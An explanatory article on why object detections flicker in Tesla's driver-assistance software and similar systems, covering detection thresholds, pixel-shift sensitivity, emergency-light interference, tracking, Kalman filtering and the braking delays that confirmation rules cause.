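# Unstable object detection in Tesla Autopilot and other automated driving systems, and the case for persistent world models

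## How a driver-assistance system builds its picture of the road

A driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software (FSD) are well-known examples. Many times a second, such a system has to work out from its sensors where the lanes run, what else is on the road and how it is all moving. Sometimes the software detects an object in one video frame, misses it in the next and finds it again in the one after, or changes its label from car to lorry and back. Flicker is any such appearance, disappearance or relabelling that doesn't match a change in the world.

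Tesla drivers can see what looks like unstable detection on the car's touchscreen, which shows the car's surroundings. A lorry parked at the kerb may vanish from the screen, return a moment later and change shape, while the real lorry has not moved. In the Tesla Motors Club forum thread *Is there any official information on why nearby cars jump around*, an owner noted that the cars in front held much steadier on the display than other nearby cars, and guessed that the forward radar made the difference. The display can also mislabel objects. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display* describes a freight train that appeared on the screen as a set of articulated lorries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed that this needed fixing. How much these errors matter for safety depends on where they arise in the processing between the camera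 and the brakes.

### From camera frame to brakes

A conventional system uses separate software for perception, planning and control, and each stage passes its results to the next. Most developers of automated driving still use this design, according to a Tesla executive's account in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Tesla used it for years before moving to a single large network, but the stages are easiest to see in the conventional design.

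Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph towards a lorry that has stopped in its lane. The driver-assistance system starts with a camera image, which is a grid of coloured pixels. In *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, a talk to computer-vision researchers, Elluswamy (2022), the engineer who now leads Tesla's AI team, said the company's cars then had eight 1.2-megapixel cameras, each taking 36 frames a second. At that rate, a new frame arrives about every 28 milliseconds, and the car travels about 80 centimetres between frames.

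The image goes to a detector, a neural network that reports the location and type of each object it finds. The detector gives each possible object a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.6 means the detector is right six times in ten only if its makers trained and adjusted it so that scores match accuracy. Most of the possible objects are wrong, so the software discards any that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a lorry scores 0.55 in one frame and 0.48 in the next, the software keeps the lorry in the first frame and discards it in the second, even though the image may have changed very little.

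The system also needs to know where the lorry is in space, and a single camera does not measure distance. Software has to infer it from the image, which is hard for distant objects because a long stretch of road fits into a few rows of pixels. Elluswamy told the 2022 audience that a few pixels near the horizon could have a huge influence on the three-dimensional result, and that Tesla did not want to feed such noisy data to its planning software.

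The software then joins detections of the same object over time into a track, a record that holds the object's estimated position and speed. Tracks let the software treat the lorry in this frame as the lorry in the last one, work out that it is not moving, and keep following it through a missed frame or two. The next stage predicts where each tracked object will be up to a few seconds ahead. This prediction matters even for a stationary lorry, because if the software took it for a vehicle moving at the speed of traffic, it would expect the lane to be clear by the time the car got there.

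The planner uses these forecasts to choose a path and a speed, and a controller steers, accelerates and brakes the car to follow them. Unstable detections make it harder to decide when to brake. Elluswamy put a Tesla's hardest braking at 10 or 11 metres per second squared. At 10, a car stops from 65 mph in about 42 metres. In a later talk he called 4 metres per second squared "not a light amount" of braking, and at that rate the same stop takes about 105 metres. To brake smoothly, the system must therefore start early, when the lorry is still small in the image and its score may still be hovering around the threshold. If the planner reacts to every faint detection, the car will brake for things that are not there, but waiting for certainty leaves less distance to stop.

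### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers and regulators sort these systems by who does the driving. On the scale from the standards body SAE International, a Level 2 system is driver assistance. It steers and controls the car's speed, but the human must supervise throughout. An automated driving system does the whole driving task without a supervising driver, at least in some conditions. The distinction is about who is supposed to catch a mistake, not how clever the software is. A driverless taxi has no driver to catch its mistakes, but if a Level 2 system stops detecting the stopped lorry, the driver is meant to see it and brake. Crash investigators repeatedly have to consider whether drivers manage that in time.

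Tesla operates both driver-assistance and driverless systems. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, reported that driverless Tesla taxis were carrying the public in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June. The Full Self-Driving (FSD) system that Tesla's customers use is driver assistance, despite its name.

Tesla has changed the names of its driver-assistance systems. In 2022 Elluswamy described three tiers. Basic Autopilot, on every recent Tesla, kept the car in its lane and followed the vehicle ahead. About a million cars had a more advanced highway system that could change lanes and take exits, and around 100,000 had a test version of FSD, which also handled city streets, traffic lights and turns across traffic. According to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a comparison of Tesla's and Waymo's technology, Tesla added "Supervised" to the FSD name in early 2024.

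In January 2026 Tesla stopped fitting Basic Autopilot as standard to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Basic Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control remains standard, CBT News reported. Autosteer now comes only with FSD, and Tesla has withdrawn the Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot packages. FSD costs $99 a month in the United States. The option to buy it outright for $8,000 was due to end on 14 February, according to Asianet Newsable's *What Autonomy Features Come Standard On New Tesla Vehicle Purchases*. California's motor-vehicle department had objected to Tesla's marketing, and Tesla avoided a 30-day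 suspension by agreeing to stop using the word Autopilot in the state, Carscoops reported.

Tesla has sold the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" since October, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Germany's transport ministry had called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task and the driver remains fully responsible.

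In North America, "Autopilot" is now found mostly in older cars and in the crash reports and defect files about them, while FSD is growing. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that, according to Tesla, 75% of its new North American deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 included FSD, up from 55% in the second. The company counts 1.74 million active subscriptions worldwide, though Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that this figure includes people who bought the software outright.

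### The sensors on the car

Elon Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2019 that a Tesla carried eight outward-facing cameras, a radar and usually twelve ultrasonic sensors (Fridman, in *Elon Musk*). Radar measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves. The ultrasonic sensors, in the bumpers, used sound in a similar way at very short range, mainly to help with parking.

Tesla then removed the radar and ultrasonic sensors. According to its support statement, it dropped radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022, and in most regions these cars now rely on "Tesla Vision", its name for the camera-based system. From October 2022, Tesla built Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan without ultrasonic sensors, with the Model S and Model X to follow in 2023 (IoT World Today, *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors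 From Autopilot*, 2022). Tesla capped Autosteer at 75 mph on cars without radar until May 2022 (Electrek, 2022). Whether removing radar was wise is still disputed.

Tesla's newer cars have seven or eight 5-megapixel cameras, depending on the model, according to Elluswamy's (2025) workshop talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. Such a car is called "camera-only" because it perceives other road users through cameras alone, though its driving network also takes in navigation data, sound and the car's own motion. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, still combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses.

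To a reader of an investigation, a car's build date matters as much as its software version, because a 2019 Model 3 and a 2023 Model 3 could both have Autopilot engaged but determine the distance to a lorry in quite different ways.

### What the screen shows and leaves out

Musk told Fridman that the display exists to provide "a health check on the vehicle's perception of reality". He said the software turned sensor data into a geometric model of objects and their properties, then drew it on the screen so that the driver could compare it with the view through the window. With FSD engaged, the display includes the roadway and detected objects such as other vehicles, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* instructions. Tesla's *Owners Manual* also lists road markings, stop lights, bins and poles.

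The display shows drivers only some of the system's information. Fridman asked whether Tesla had considered showing the uncertainty behind the crisp images, and Musk answered that developers had debugging views for this but that ordinary drivers would not understand them. A lorry whose detection confidence barely clears the threshold can therefore look as solid as one detected with high confidence, until the frame in which it disappears. Tesla's *Model Y Owner's Manual* (2022) also warns that the touchscreen may not display some vehicles and tells drivers never to rely on it to check whether a vehicle is present.

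When the lorry vanishes from the screen, the planner may still be tracking it. Tesla's own statements give two reasons to think so. The first came in October 2024, after owners noticed that vehicles in neighbouring lanes had stopped jumping and rotating on the display in ways that plainly did not match the road. *Tesla just fixed a four-year-old bug with Full Self-Driving visualization* (Klender, 2024) reports that Elluswamy, asked about the improvement, replied that Tesla had "fixed a four year old bug in the rendering". If so, some of what owners had taken for shaky perception since about 2020 was a fault in the drawing. However, the claim is one sentence on social media from the company responsible, with no supporting data. A rendering bug also explains jumping and spinning better than it explains a lorry that disappears or turns into a car.

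The other reason is that the planner had information the screen did not show. In 2022 Elluswamy described the handling of general obstacles, his main subject, as "not shown in the visualization". A separate network estimated which parts of the space around the car were filled, even if the software could not identify what filled them. In one of his examples, the ordinary network for moving objects could not classify an odd-looking vehicle crossing the car's path, but the second network still marked the space as occupied and moving. In a car like this, a lorry could disappear from the display while the planner still steered around it.

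By contrast, the same talk describes a case in which the perception system itself lost an object. During Tesla's internal testing, a pickup truck that looked rather like a fence stopped at a traffic light for several minutes. The network for moving objects had correctly reported a truck while it was moving, but stopped counting it as a moving object once it had stood still for long enough. A second network, which at that stage covered only static things such as walls and trees, was not built to detect trucks. Tesla redesigned the system so that one network covered both moving and static objects. Flicker on the screen is therefore evidence about some of the system's outputs, but the driver cannot tell whether it comes from a real loss that reaches the planner, a real loss that other software corrects, or the drawing alone.

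Tesla's more recent designs make the screen even harder to interpret. According to Elluswamy in 2025, a single network now turns video into driving commands without first producing an explicit list of vehicles. The network can still output such a list, which engineers use to find faults, but he called everything except the control actions "auxiliary". The car no longer relies on the list to decide when to brake, but an unstable list may still be a symptom of instability inside the network, since the same network produces both the list and the driving commands.

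FSD version 15, which reached its first users in November 2026, also changed the display. Its "Reality View" recreates the street around the car in real time (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). TMTPost's *四大工程秘密* contrasts the near-photographic result, down to the lights on roadside trees, with the plain grey models it replaces. An AI model with a billion parameters generates the view as video, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*. A video generator can smooth over gaps, so a steady lorry on this display is weak evidence that the driving network is tracking it steadily. A proper test would record the display, the network's internal outputs and its driving commands on the same stretch of road and compare them frame by frame. Tesla's remarks about rendering and auxiliary outputs do not provide that comparison.

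### Who investigates when it goes wrong

In the United States, such records tend to become public only after a crash, through one of two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot compel a carmaker to follow them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles. It investigates suspected safety defects in two stages, a preliminary evaluation and then an engineering analysis. It can press a manufacturer to recall the cars, and order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. For a software fault, the recall may be an over-the-air update.

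The two agencies also ask different questions about perception. After fatal Autopilot crashes in Florida in 2016 and 2019, Miller writes, the NTSB found that the vision systems had failed to detect the side of a white lorry against a bright sky. NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 to find out whether the software in some 2.4 million cars could "detect and respond appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". An NTSB report can trace one car's data almost second by second, so it is more useful for working out why a system failed, but a single crash cannot show how common that cause is. NHTSA's files cover whole fleets, but much of their information comes from drivers' complaints and manufacturers' crash reports, which often record that a car braked or failed to brake but not what its software had detected.

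## Why detections flicker from one frame to the next

Crash files rarely record what the software detected, so most of the evidence on flicker comes from researchers who run detectors on recorded video. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026), a study of video detection on small, low-power computers, defines "detector flicker" as a brief miss in which the detector finds an object with high confidence in one frame but scores it below the threshold in the next, although the object is still visible. The causes it lists are partial occlusion (something hides part of the object), changes in lighting, motion blur and changes in apparent size. This definition excludes changes of label and false objects that appear and disappear, which also count as flicker in the general sense.

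The underlying problem is that a single-frame detector bases each decision entirely on the present frame, with no record of a lorry that stood in the same place 28 milliseconds earlier.

### Thresholds and overlapping boxes

Suppose a detector scores a stationary lorry in six successive frames, and the software discards anything below 0.5.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
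| Score | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Lorry reported? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The lorry switches between detected and undetected four times, though its score never changes by more than 0.14 from one frame to the next. At 36 frames a second, the sequence lasts about 140 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 4 metres.

A threshold of 0.4 would keep the lorry in all six frames but also let in more false detections. Raising it to 0.6 would stop the flicker, but only because the system would miss the lorry in every frame. Wherever the makers set the threshold, some objects will have scores that move above and below it.

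The next source of instability is non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. A detector often proposes several slightly different boxes for one object. To decide whether two boxes are duplicates, the software divides the area they share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). If two boxes of the same class have an IoU above a limit, commonly 0.5, the software keeps the one with the higher score and deletes the other.

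Non-maximum suppression can delete a real vehicle when two vehicles overlap in the image. Suppose one car is partly behind another, and their boxes are equally tall and 100 pixels wide. If the boxes are offset horizontally by 34 pixels, the IoU is 0.493 and the software keeps both cars. At 33 pixels, the IoU is 0.504 and the software deletes the lower-scoring car, however high its score. *Object Permanence in Object Detection* (Fürst, Bhugra and colleagues, 2022) singles out occlusion as the case where this kind of suppression causes trouble.

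Labels can flip in a similar way. If a boxy vehicle scores 0.52 as a lorry and 0.49 as a car, a slight change in the image can make the car score higher.

Some newer detectors skip the removal step because they learn to output one box per object, but they still flicker. Two of the three detectors that Taherin and colleagues tested, YOLO26x and RF-DETR-Large, work this way, and both often missed objects they had detected shortly before.

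### Shifts of a few pixels

Scores also change when the image shifts by an amount too small for a person to notice. As a car moves, objects in its camera image shift by pixels or fractions of a pixel between frames. Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filters across the whole image. Engineers commonly assumed that if an object moved, the network's response would move with it and otherwise stay the same.

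In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss showed that this assumption was wrong. They shifted pictures by one pixel and counted how often a network's first-choice label changed. The rate approached 30% when they placed a shrunken picture on a black background. It was 6% or 7% for three of the networks when they used ordinary crops of photographs.

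Detections flicker mainly because networks save computation by repeatedly shrinking their internal maps of the image, for example by keeping only the larger of each pair of neighbouring values. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a simple example. The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 shrinks to 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one place, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which loses the pattern. Only a shift by a whole multiple of the shrinking factor is sure to preserve the pattern, and the factors multiply from layer to layer. In one network that Azulay and Weiss examined, the overall factor was 60 in each direction, so only 1 in 3,600 possible shifts was sure to preserve it.

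Zhang's remedy was to blur the internal maps slightly before shrinking them, a standard step in signal processing. In ResNet50, a widely used network, the blur raised the share of shifted pairs that received the same label by up to 2.1 percentage points and also slightly improved accuracy.

Those early tests used classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, tested three detectors. They shifted each image by at most one pixel and searched for the combinations of shifts that gave the best and worst mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the gap between best and worst was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet, about as large as the differences between the detectors. These gaps compare extremes, so a typical one-pixel shift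 has a smaller effect. In one pair of images, the label on the same animal switched between elephant and cow. Zhang's blur narrowed the gap by about 30% in the two detectors retrained with it. A finer output grid for CenterNet barely helped.

Newer networks are more stable, but a small shift in the image can still change their output. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested DINOv2, a large vision model trained on a huge image collection. A random one-pixel shift changed its label for 2.4% of images, compared with 5.5% for ResNet50. The model's internal description of the image was less stable than its labels. The other picture that most closely matched this description changed for 15% of images under a random one-pixel shift and for 38% under the worst one. The stability of the description may be more relevant to driving, because a detector built on such a model uses the description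 rather than the label.

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, report that plain vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. Their baseline, a hybrid of the two designs, kept the same label for 89.8% of images after a random shift in half-pixel steps. Their redesigned version kept it for 99.4% with almost the same accuracy, which nearly solves the problem for still images, but it took 487 hours to train instead of 69. Simpler fixes are less complete. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a modified convolutional network whose accuracy still rises and falls as the shift moves in and out of step with the network's shrinking of the image.

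### Changes in what the camera records

Partial occlusion removes some of the evidence for an object. In an example from Fürst and colleagues, a pedestrian passes behind a street light, and Faster R-CNN cannot find the person during the 30-frame occlusion. This detector first proposes regions that might contain an object, then examines each region in a second stage. When the researchers also gave the second stage the boxes from earlier frames, the same network found the pedestrian without retraining. Enough of the person must therefore have been visible to support a detection. The failure probably occurred in the first stage, which had only one ambiguous frame to work from.

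Motion blur smears an object's edges when the object or the camera moves during the exposure. It is worst in dim light, when exposures are longer. Evidence on how much blur affects detection is mixed. In *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022) sharpened videos of streets and public places before running four detectors on them. Sharpening raised the consistency of the detectors' output between frames by 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points. In *SS-SFR* (2024), simulated defocus lowered average accuracy by only about 0.6% to 1.9% on computer-generated driving scenes. The two results can both be right, because defocus affects every frame alike while motion blur comes and goes, and because average accuracy can stay steady while individual objects disappear and return.

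Exposure changes alter an object's brightness and contrast but not its shape. When a car comes out from under a bridge, the camera takes a moment to adjust, and for a few frames a pale lorry may be almost as bright as the sky behind it. Random sensor noise also makes successive frames differ, though smoothing it out did not help in tests by Tung and colleagues, probably because their videos contained little noise.

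Distance makes most of these disturbances worse, because a distant object covers few pixels and each one matters more. Overlap tests are also stricter for small boxes. Two boxes 100 pixels wide must be 34 pixels apart horizontally before their IoU falls below 0.5, but for boxes 10 pixels wide, 4 pixels is enough. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (Borji, 2022) found that moving a detector's predicted boxes by a single pixel reduced mAP by 8.4% overall and by 23.1% for small objects. Much tracking software uses the same overlap test to match detections between frames, so a distant lorry can seem to vanish when its box has only shifted slightly.

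*Following the Flow* (2026) reports a similar problem with small objects recorded by event cameras, which capture changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. Existing methods tended to respond to these objects in short bursts with frequent gaps.

Developers usually train networks to ignore small changes by showing them randomly shifted and resized copies of each picture. According to Azulay and Weiss, the resulting tolerance extends only to images very similar to those in the training set. In one of their examples, a barely visible change in an otter's posture sharply lowered the network's score for the right answer. An unfamiliar shape or pose, such as an overturned lorry or a person bent over a bicycle, may therefore receive a lower and less steady score than usual. Of Manfredi and Wang's three detectors, CenterNet was the only one trained extensively with random cropping,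 yet it was the most sensitive to shifts.

### Why training gives no reward for stability

Developers usually train a detector on separate labelled images. For each image, the training software computes a penalty based on how the detector's output differs from the labels, then adjusts the network to reduce it. The penalty does not measure whether detections are consistent from one frame to the next.

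Training can penalise a steady detection and a flickering one equally. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gives to the correct answer. If a network scores a lorry 0.55 in two successive frames, the total penalty is 1.20. If it scores the lorry 0.67 and then 0.45, the total is also 1.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the first pair of scores produces a detection in both frames, but the second pair produces one only in the first frame.

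Training raises the confidence scores of real objects, and if a network gives every real lorry a score of 0.95, its detections of lorries will seldom flicker. This stability is a by-product of confidence, so it is strongest for large, clear, ordinary objects and weakest for difficult ones.

The usual accuracy score doesn't measure flicker either. Tung and colleagues show two frames, taken 0.03 seconds apart, in which a detector finds three of four people each time. It misses a woman in the first frame and a man in the second, but its accuracy is the same in both. Popular image datasets can't reveal flicker because most of their images look nothing alike.

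Developers who want stable detections have to make stability a separate training goal. *Learn Temporal Consistency For Robust Satellite Video Detector* (2026) adds a second penalty, designed to keep the network's internal features for an object consistent between neighbouring frames. This kind of training needs video with each object's identity labelled across frames, which is scarcer than labelled photographs.

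### How often detectors flicker

Tung and colleagues set out to measure consistency directly. They take two adjacent frames and consider only the objects that are really present in both. They then count the objects that the detector finds in one frame and misses in the other:

consistency = (objects present in both frames − objects detected in only one) ÷ objects present in both frames

If two people appear in both frames and the detector loses one of them, consistency is 50%. A video's consistency is the average over all pairs of adjacent frames.

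The researchers tested Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD on 11 videos from the MOT Challenge, a collection for testing tracking software in which every object has its own identity label. They used an overlap limit of 0.5 and a confidence threshold of 0.7. Consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. The two-stage detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, were more accurate and more consistent than the other two. Combining sharpening with image compression raised average consistency by 1.3 to 5.1 points.

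At 30 frames a second, even the top figure of 97.1% means that an average object switches between detected and missed almost once a second. At 83.2%, it switches about five times a second. Occlusion probably causes some of the switching, because some of the videos show crowds.

High consistency is not enough by itself, however. The lorry in the table above has a consistency of 20%, because its state changes in four of the five adjacent pairs. If the threshold rose to 0.7, the detector would miss the lorry in every frame, and its consistency would be 100%.

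In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used such lapses to find cars that a detector had missed, without paying people to label the video. Their software followed each detected car and predicted its position in the next frame. If no detection overlapped the prediction by at least half, the software marked a possible miss, and a second program classified the miss as real or false. They trained the whole system on scenes from a video game, then tested it on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings. With the best of three detectors, it reached an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Treating every lapse as an error, without the second program, gave 0.87.

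They also compared the two images from a stereo camera, which show the same instant from slightly different positions. Detectors still found cars in one image and missed them in the other, which is good evidence that a small change of viewpoint can cause a miss even when nothing has moved. The method cannot reveal an object that the detector never finds, which is a serious limit. *PTC-IoU* (2026) applies a related idea to judging detection quality without labels, by measuring how much of a detector's confidence persists in matching boxes from one frame to the next.

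The most recent figures come from Taherin and colleagues, who ran three current detectors on 200 dashcam clips with a threshold of 0.5. Their software predicted where each confirmed object should appear and checked for a matching detection. In 61% of the frames on which YOLO26x ran, at least one confirmed object had no matching detection. The figure was 56% for both YOLO11x and RF-DETR-Large.

These are the percentages of frames in which at least one object was lost, which is more likely on a busy street. The frames were a fifth of a second apart, much longer than the gap between frames in a car's live video. Some unmatched objects may have gone out of sight, or the prediction may have been wrong. But accuracy rose from 0.577 to 0.617 when the software filled short gaps with predicted boxes, which indicates that the detector had missed many objects that were still in view.

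### Flashing emergency lights

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied flashing emergency lights as a cause of flicker on real roads. The researchers wanted to know whether the lights could disturb detection because Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes.

The researchers recorded cars fitted with emergency lights through seven commercial driver-assistance cameras. Two were in cars with Level 2 systems, a Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed "manufacturer C". The other five were devices from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing that offer lane or collision warnings. They then ran four openly available detectors on the footage: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

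In one test, the front camera of a 2023 Model 3 filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. The detectors' scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but swung widely with them on, falling below 0.4 for YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In two frames the researchers compared, SSD's score for the car was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

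Light scattering inside the lens changed the car's colours in the image, and the detection scores rose and fell with the flashes. In a recording of blue lights, the scores did this about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured from the same type of lamp. This match makes chance or ordinary camera noise an unlikely explanation.

The size of the effect depended on the lights and the surroundings. With one set of blue lights, Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames. With a red and blue set, 20% of its scores were below 0.4. The scores swung more in darkness and stayed high in bright daylight. Three standard trackers run on one of the recordings did not make up for the lost detections.

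Feldman and colleagues also built a countermeasure that removes the flare from the image and adds a detector retrained on pictures of emergency lights. It raised the average score by 0.20 and the lowest score by 0.33 on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. It can process 30 to 50 frames a second, fast enough for many car cameras.

The study used a production car's camera but not its software. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detectors, and they warn that their findings may not match the technical causes of the crashes. The other studies did not test production software either, since the shift tests used research networks and still pictures, and the consistency studies ran research detectors on recorded video. These studies show that the mechanisms exist and are common in the kinds of network that carmakers draw on. But their percentages are a poor guide to how often a production car loses an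 object, because its software may combine several cameras and many frames.

There is much less public evidence from production systems. Tesla has described one real case in which its network stopped counting a pickup truck as a moving object, but did not report how often this happens. When Feldman and colleagues reported their results, Tesla replied that such changes to the environment fell outside its programme for reporting security flaws. NHTSA said it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present", but did not say whether unstable detection was the reason.

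## How tracking bridges missed frames, and what it costs in time

If a detector misses a lorry in one frame out of ten, the tracking software can continue the lorry's track through each missed frame. But software that ignores brief gaps and one-off detections takes longer to confirm that a new object is real and to drop the track of one that has gone.

### Tracking by detection

The usual method is tracking by detection. The tracker works from the detector's boxes, not from the image itself, and repeats these steps for every frame:

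1. It predicts where each tracked object should now be, from the object's last estimated position and speed.
2. It matches these predictions to the new detections.
3. If a track has a match, the software moves its estimates towards the new detection.
4. If a detection matches no track, the software starts a tentative track, which it usually withholds from the planner until more detections confirm it.
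5. If a track has no match, the software keeps it going by prediction alone, which engineers call coasting. After too many misses, it deletes the track.

A simple tracker matches new detections to the objects it is already tracking by scoring every possible pairing on how well the boxes overlap, then picking the set with the best total. According to *MotionSync* (2026), which describes a tracking method for three-dimensional data, the nearest detection is often the wrong match in dense traffic or when one object hides another. An overlap score also can't rule out a match that would require a car to reverse direction or triple in size.

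*MotionSync* therefore checks whether a match is physically possible. It measures the distance r between the predicted and detected positions and calculates the acceleration needed to produce it, 2r/Δt², where Δt is the time between frames. If the frames are half a second apart, a gap of 0.5 metres implies an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking. At ten frames a second, the same gap implies 100 metres per second squared, which is beyond any car. At 36 frames a second, a gap of one centimetre implies 26 metres per second squared, so a test at that rate has to allow for small errors in the boxes.

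The research vehicle in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) runs a separate tracker for each class of object, plus one for objects it cannot classify. It extends each track four seconds into the future and passes the forecasts to the planner. Separate trackers let the software apply different motion rules to pedestrians and lorries, but it then has to keep an object's history when the object's label changes. Losing that history was a factor in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

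Some developers have replaced these hand-written steps. Motional, a driverless car developer, describes a single learned model that combines sensor information, matches detections to tracks and estimates motion in one pass.

### The Kalman filter

Many trackers predict and correct with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026), the filter tracks each road user's position, velocity and acceleration in two directions. The detector supplies only the position, and the filter estimates the rest.

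The filter has two prediction equations, which it applies at every frame:

x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

It applies three more when a detection matches the track:

K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻)

P = (I − K H) P⁻

The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the state: the filter's current estimates, such as position and speed |
| P | the covariance: how uncertain those estimates are, and how their errors go together |
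| x⁻, P⁻ | the state and covariance after prediction, before any correction |
| F | the rule of motion that carries the state forward by one frame |
| Q | the uncertainty added at each frame because objects may turn, brake or accelerate |
| z | the new measurement from the detector |
| H | the matrix that picks out the parts of the state that the detector measures |
| R | the uncertainty of the measurement |
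| K | the gain: how far to move the estimates towards the measurement |
| I | the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged |
| ᵀ, ⁻¹ | the transpose and the inverse of a matrix |

For a lorry on a straight road, x could hold just the lorry's position along the road and its speed. F would then add the speed times 1/36 of a second to the position and leave the speed unchanged.

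Suppose the filter predicts that the lorry is 80 metres away, with a variance of 1 (a typical error of 1 metre). The detector measures 82 metres, with a variance of 4 (a typical error of 2 metres). For distance alone, the gain is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the measurement, to 80.4 metres. Combining the prediction with the measurement reduces the variance to 0.8.

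If the detector misses the lorry, the filter runs only the two prediction equations. The estimated position keeps moving at the last known speed, and P grows by Q with no measurement to reduce it. Taherin and colleagues used a ten-number filter that also tracked box size in their flicker study. They point out that when Q is fixed, uncertainty grows equally fast for a parked car and a speeding one. It reflects the time since the last detection, not how far the object could have moved.

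The filter can estimate speed from positions alone because P links the two. If an object is repeatedly detected further along the road than predicted, the filter moves its position estimate forward and raises its speed estimate. This takes several frames, so a new track begins with a poor speed estimate. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports a test with a stationary car on a racetrack. The software initialised the stationary car's speed to that of the racing car. When tracking began, at a distance of 68.81 metres, it estimated the stationary car's speed at 6.64 metres per second, and the estimate then fell to almost zero. Even the first estimate was useful, because it showed that the racing car was closing fast.

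### Waiting for confirmation

Many new detections are false, so trackers do not act on every one. Suppose shadows at one spot on the road produce a false detection in 1% of frames. At 36 frames a second, that is about one every three seconds. If the software waits for three detections in a row, and each false detection is independent of the last, the chance that any three consecutive frames all contain a false detection is one in a million. At the same frame rate, that would happen about once every eight hours.

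The same rule delays the response to real objects. If the detector finds an object with probability p in each frame, independently of the others, the average wait for three detections in a row is:

average wait in frames = 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

The wait rises steeply as p falls, because every miss resets the count to zero. The table gives the result at 36 frames per second for a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph).

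| Chance of detection per frame | Average wait | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 frames | 0.08 s | 2.5 m |
| 90% | 3.7 frames | 0.10 s | 3.1 m |
| 60% | 9.1 frames | 0.25 s | 7.6 m |
| 40% | 24.4 frames | 0.68 s | 20.3 m |

Some waits are much longer than the average. At a 60% chance of detection, about one object in ten is still unconfirmed after half a second, by which time the car has travelled 15 metres. The stationary lorry in the earlier example, whose scores hovered around 0.5, would also fail this test, because the detector found it in four of six frames but never in three in a row.

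The delay matters more when the car has less room to stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 112 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If it travels 7.6 of those metres before braking, it has to brake only slightly harder, at 4.3. If the car in front swerves aside and reveals a stopped lorry 50 metres ahead, however, the car must brake at 9 metres per second squared if it starts at once, and at 10.6 if it first travels 7.6 metres. The higher figure is about as hard as a Tesla can brake, so the delay leaves almost no margin.

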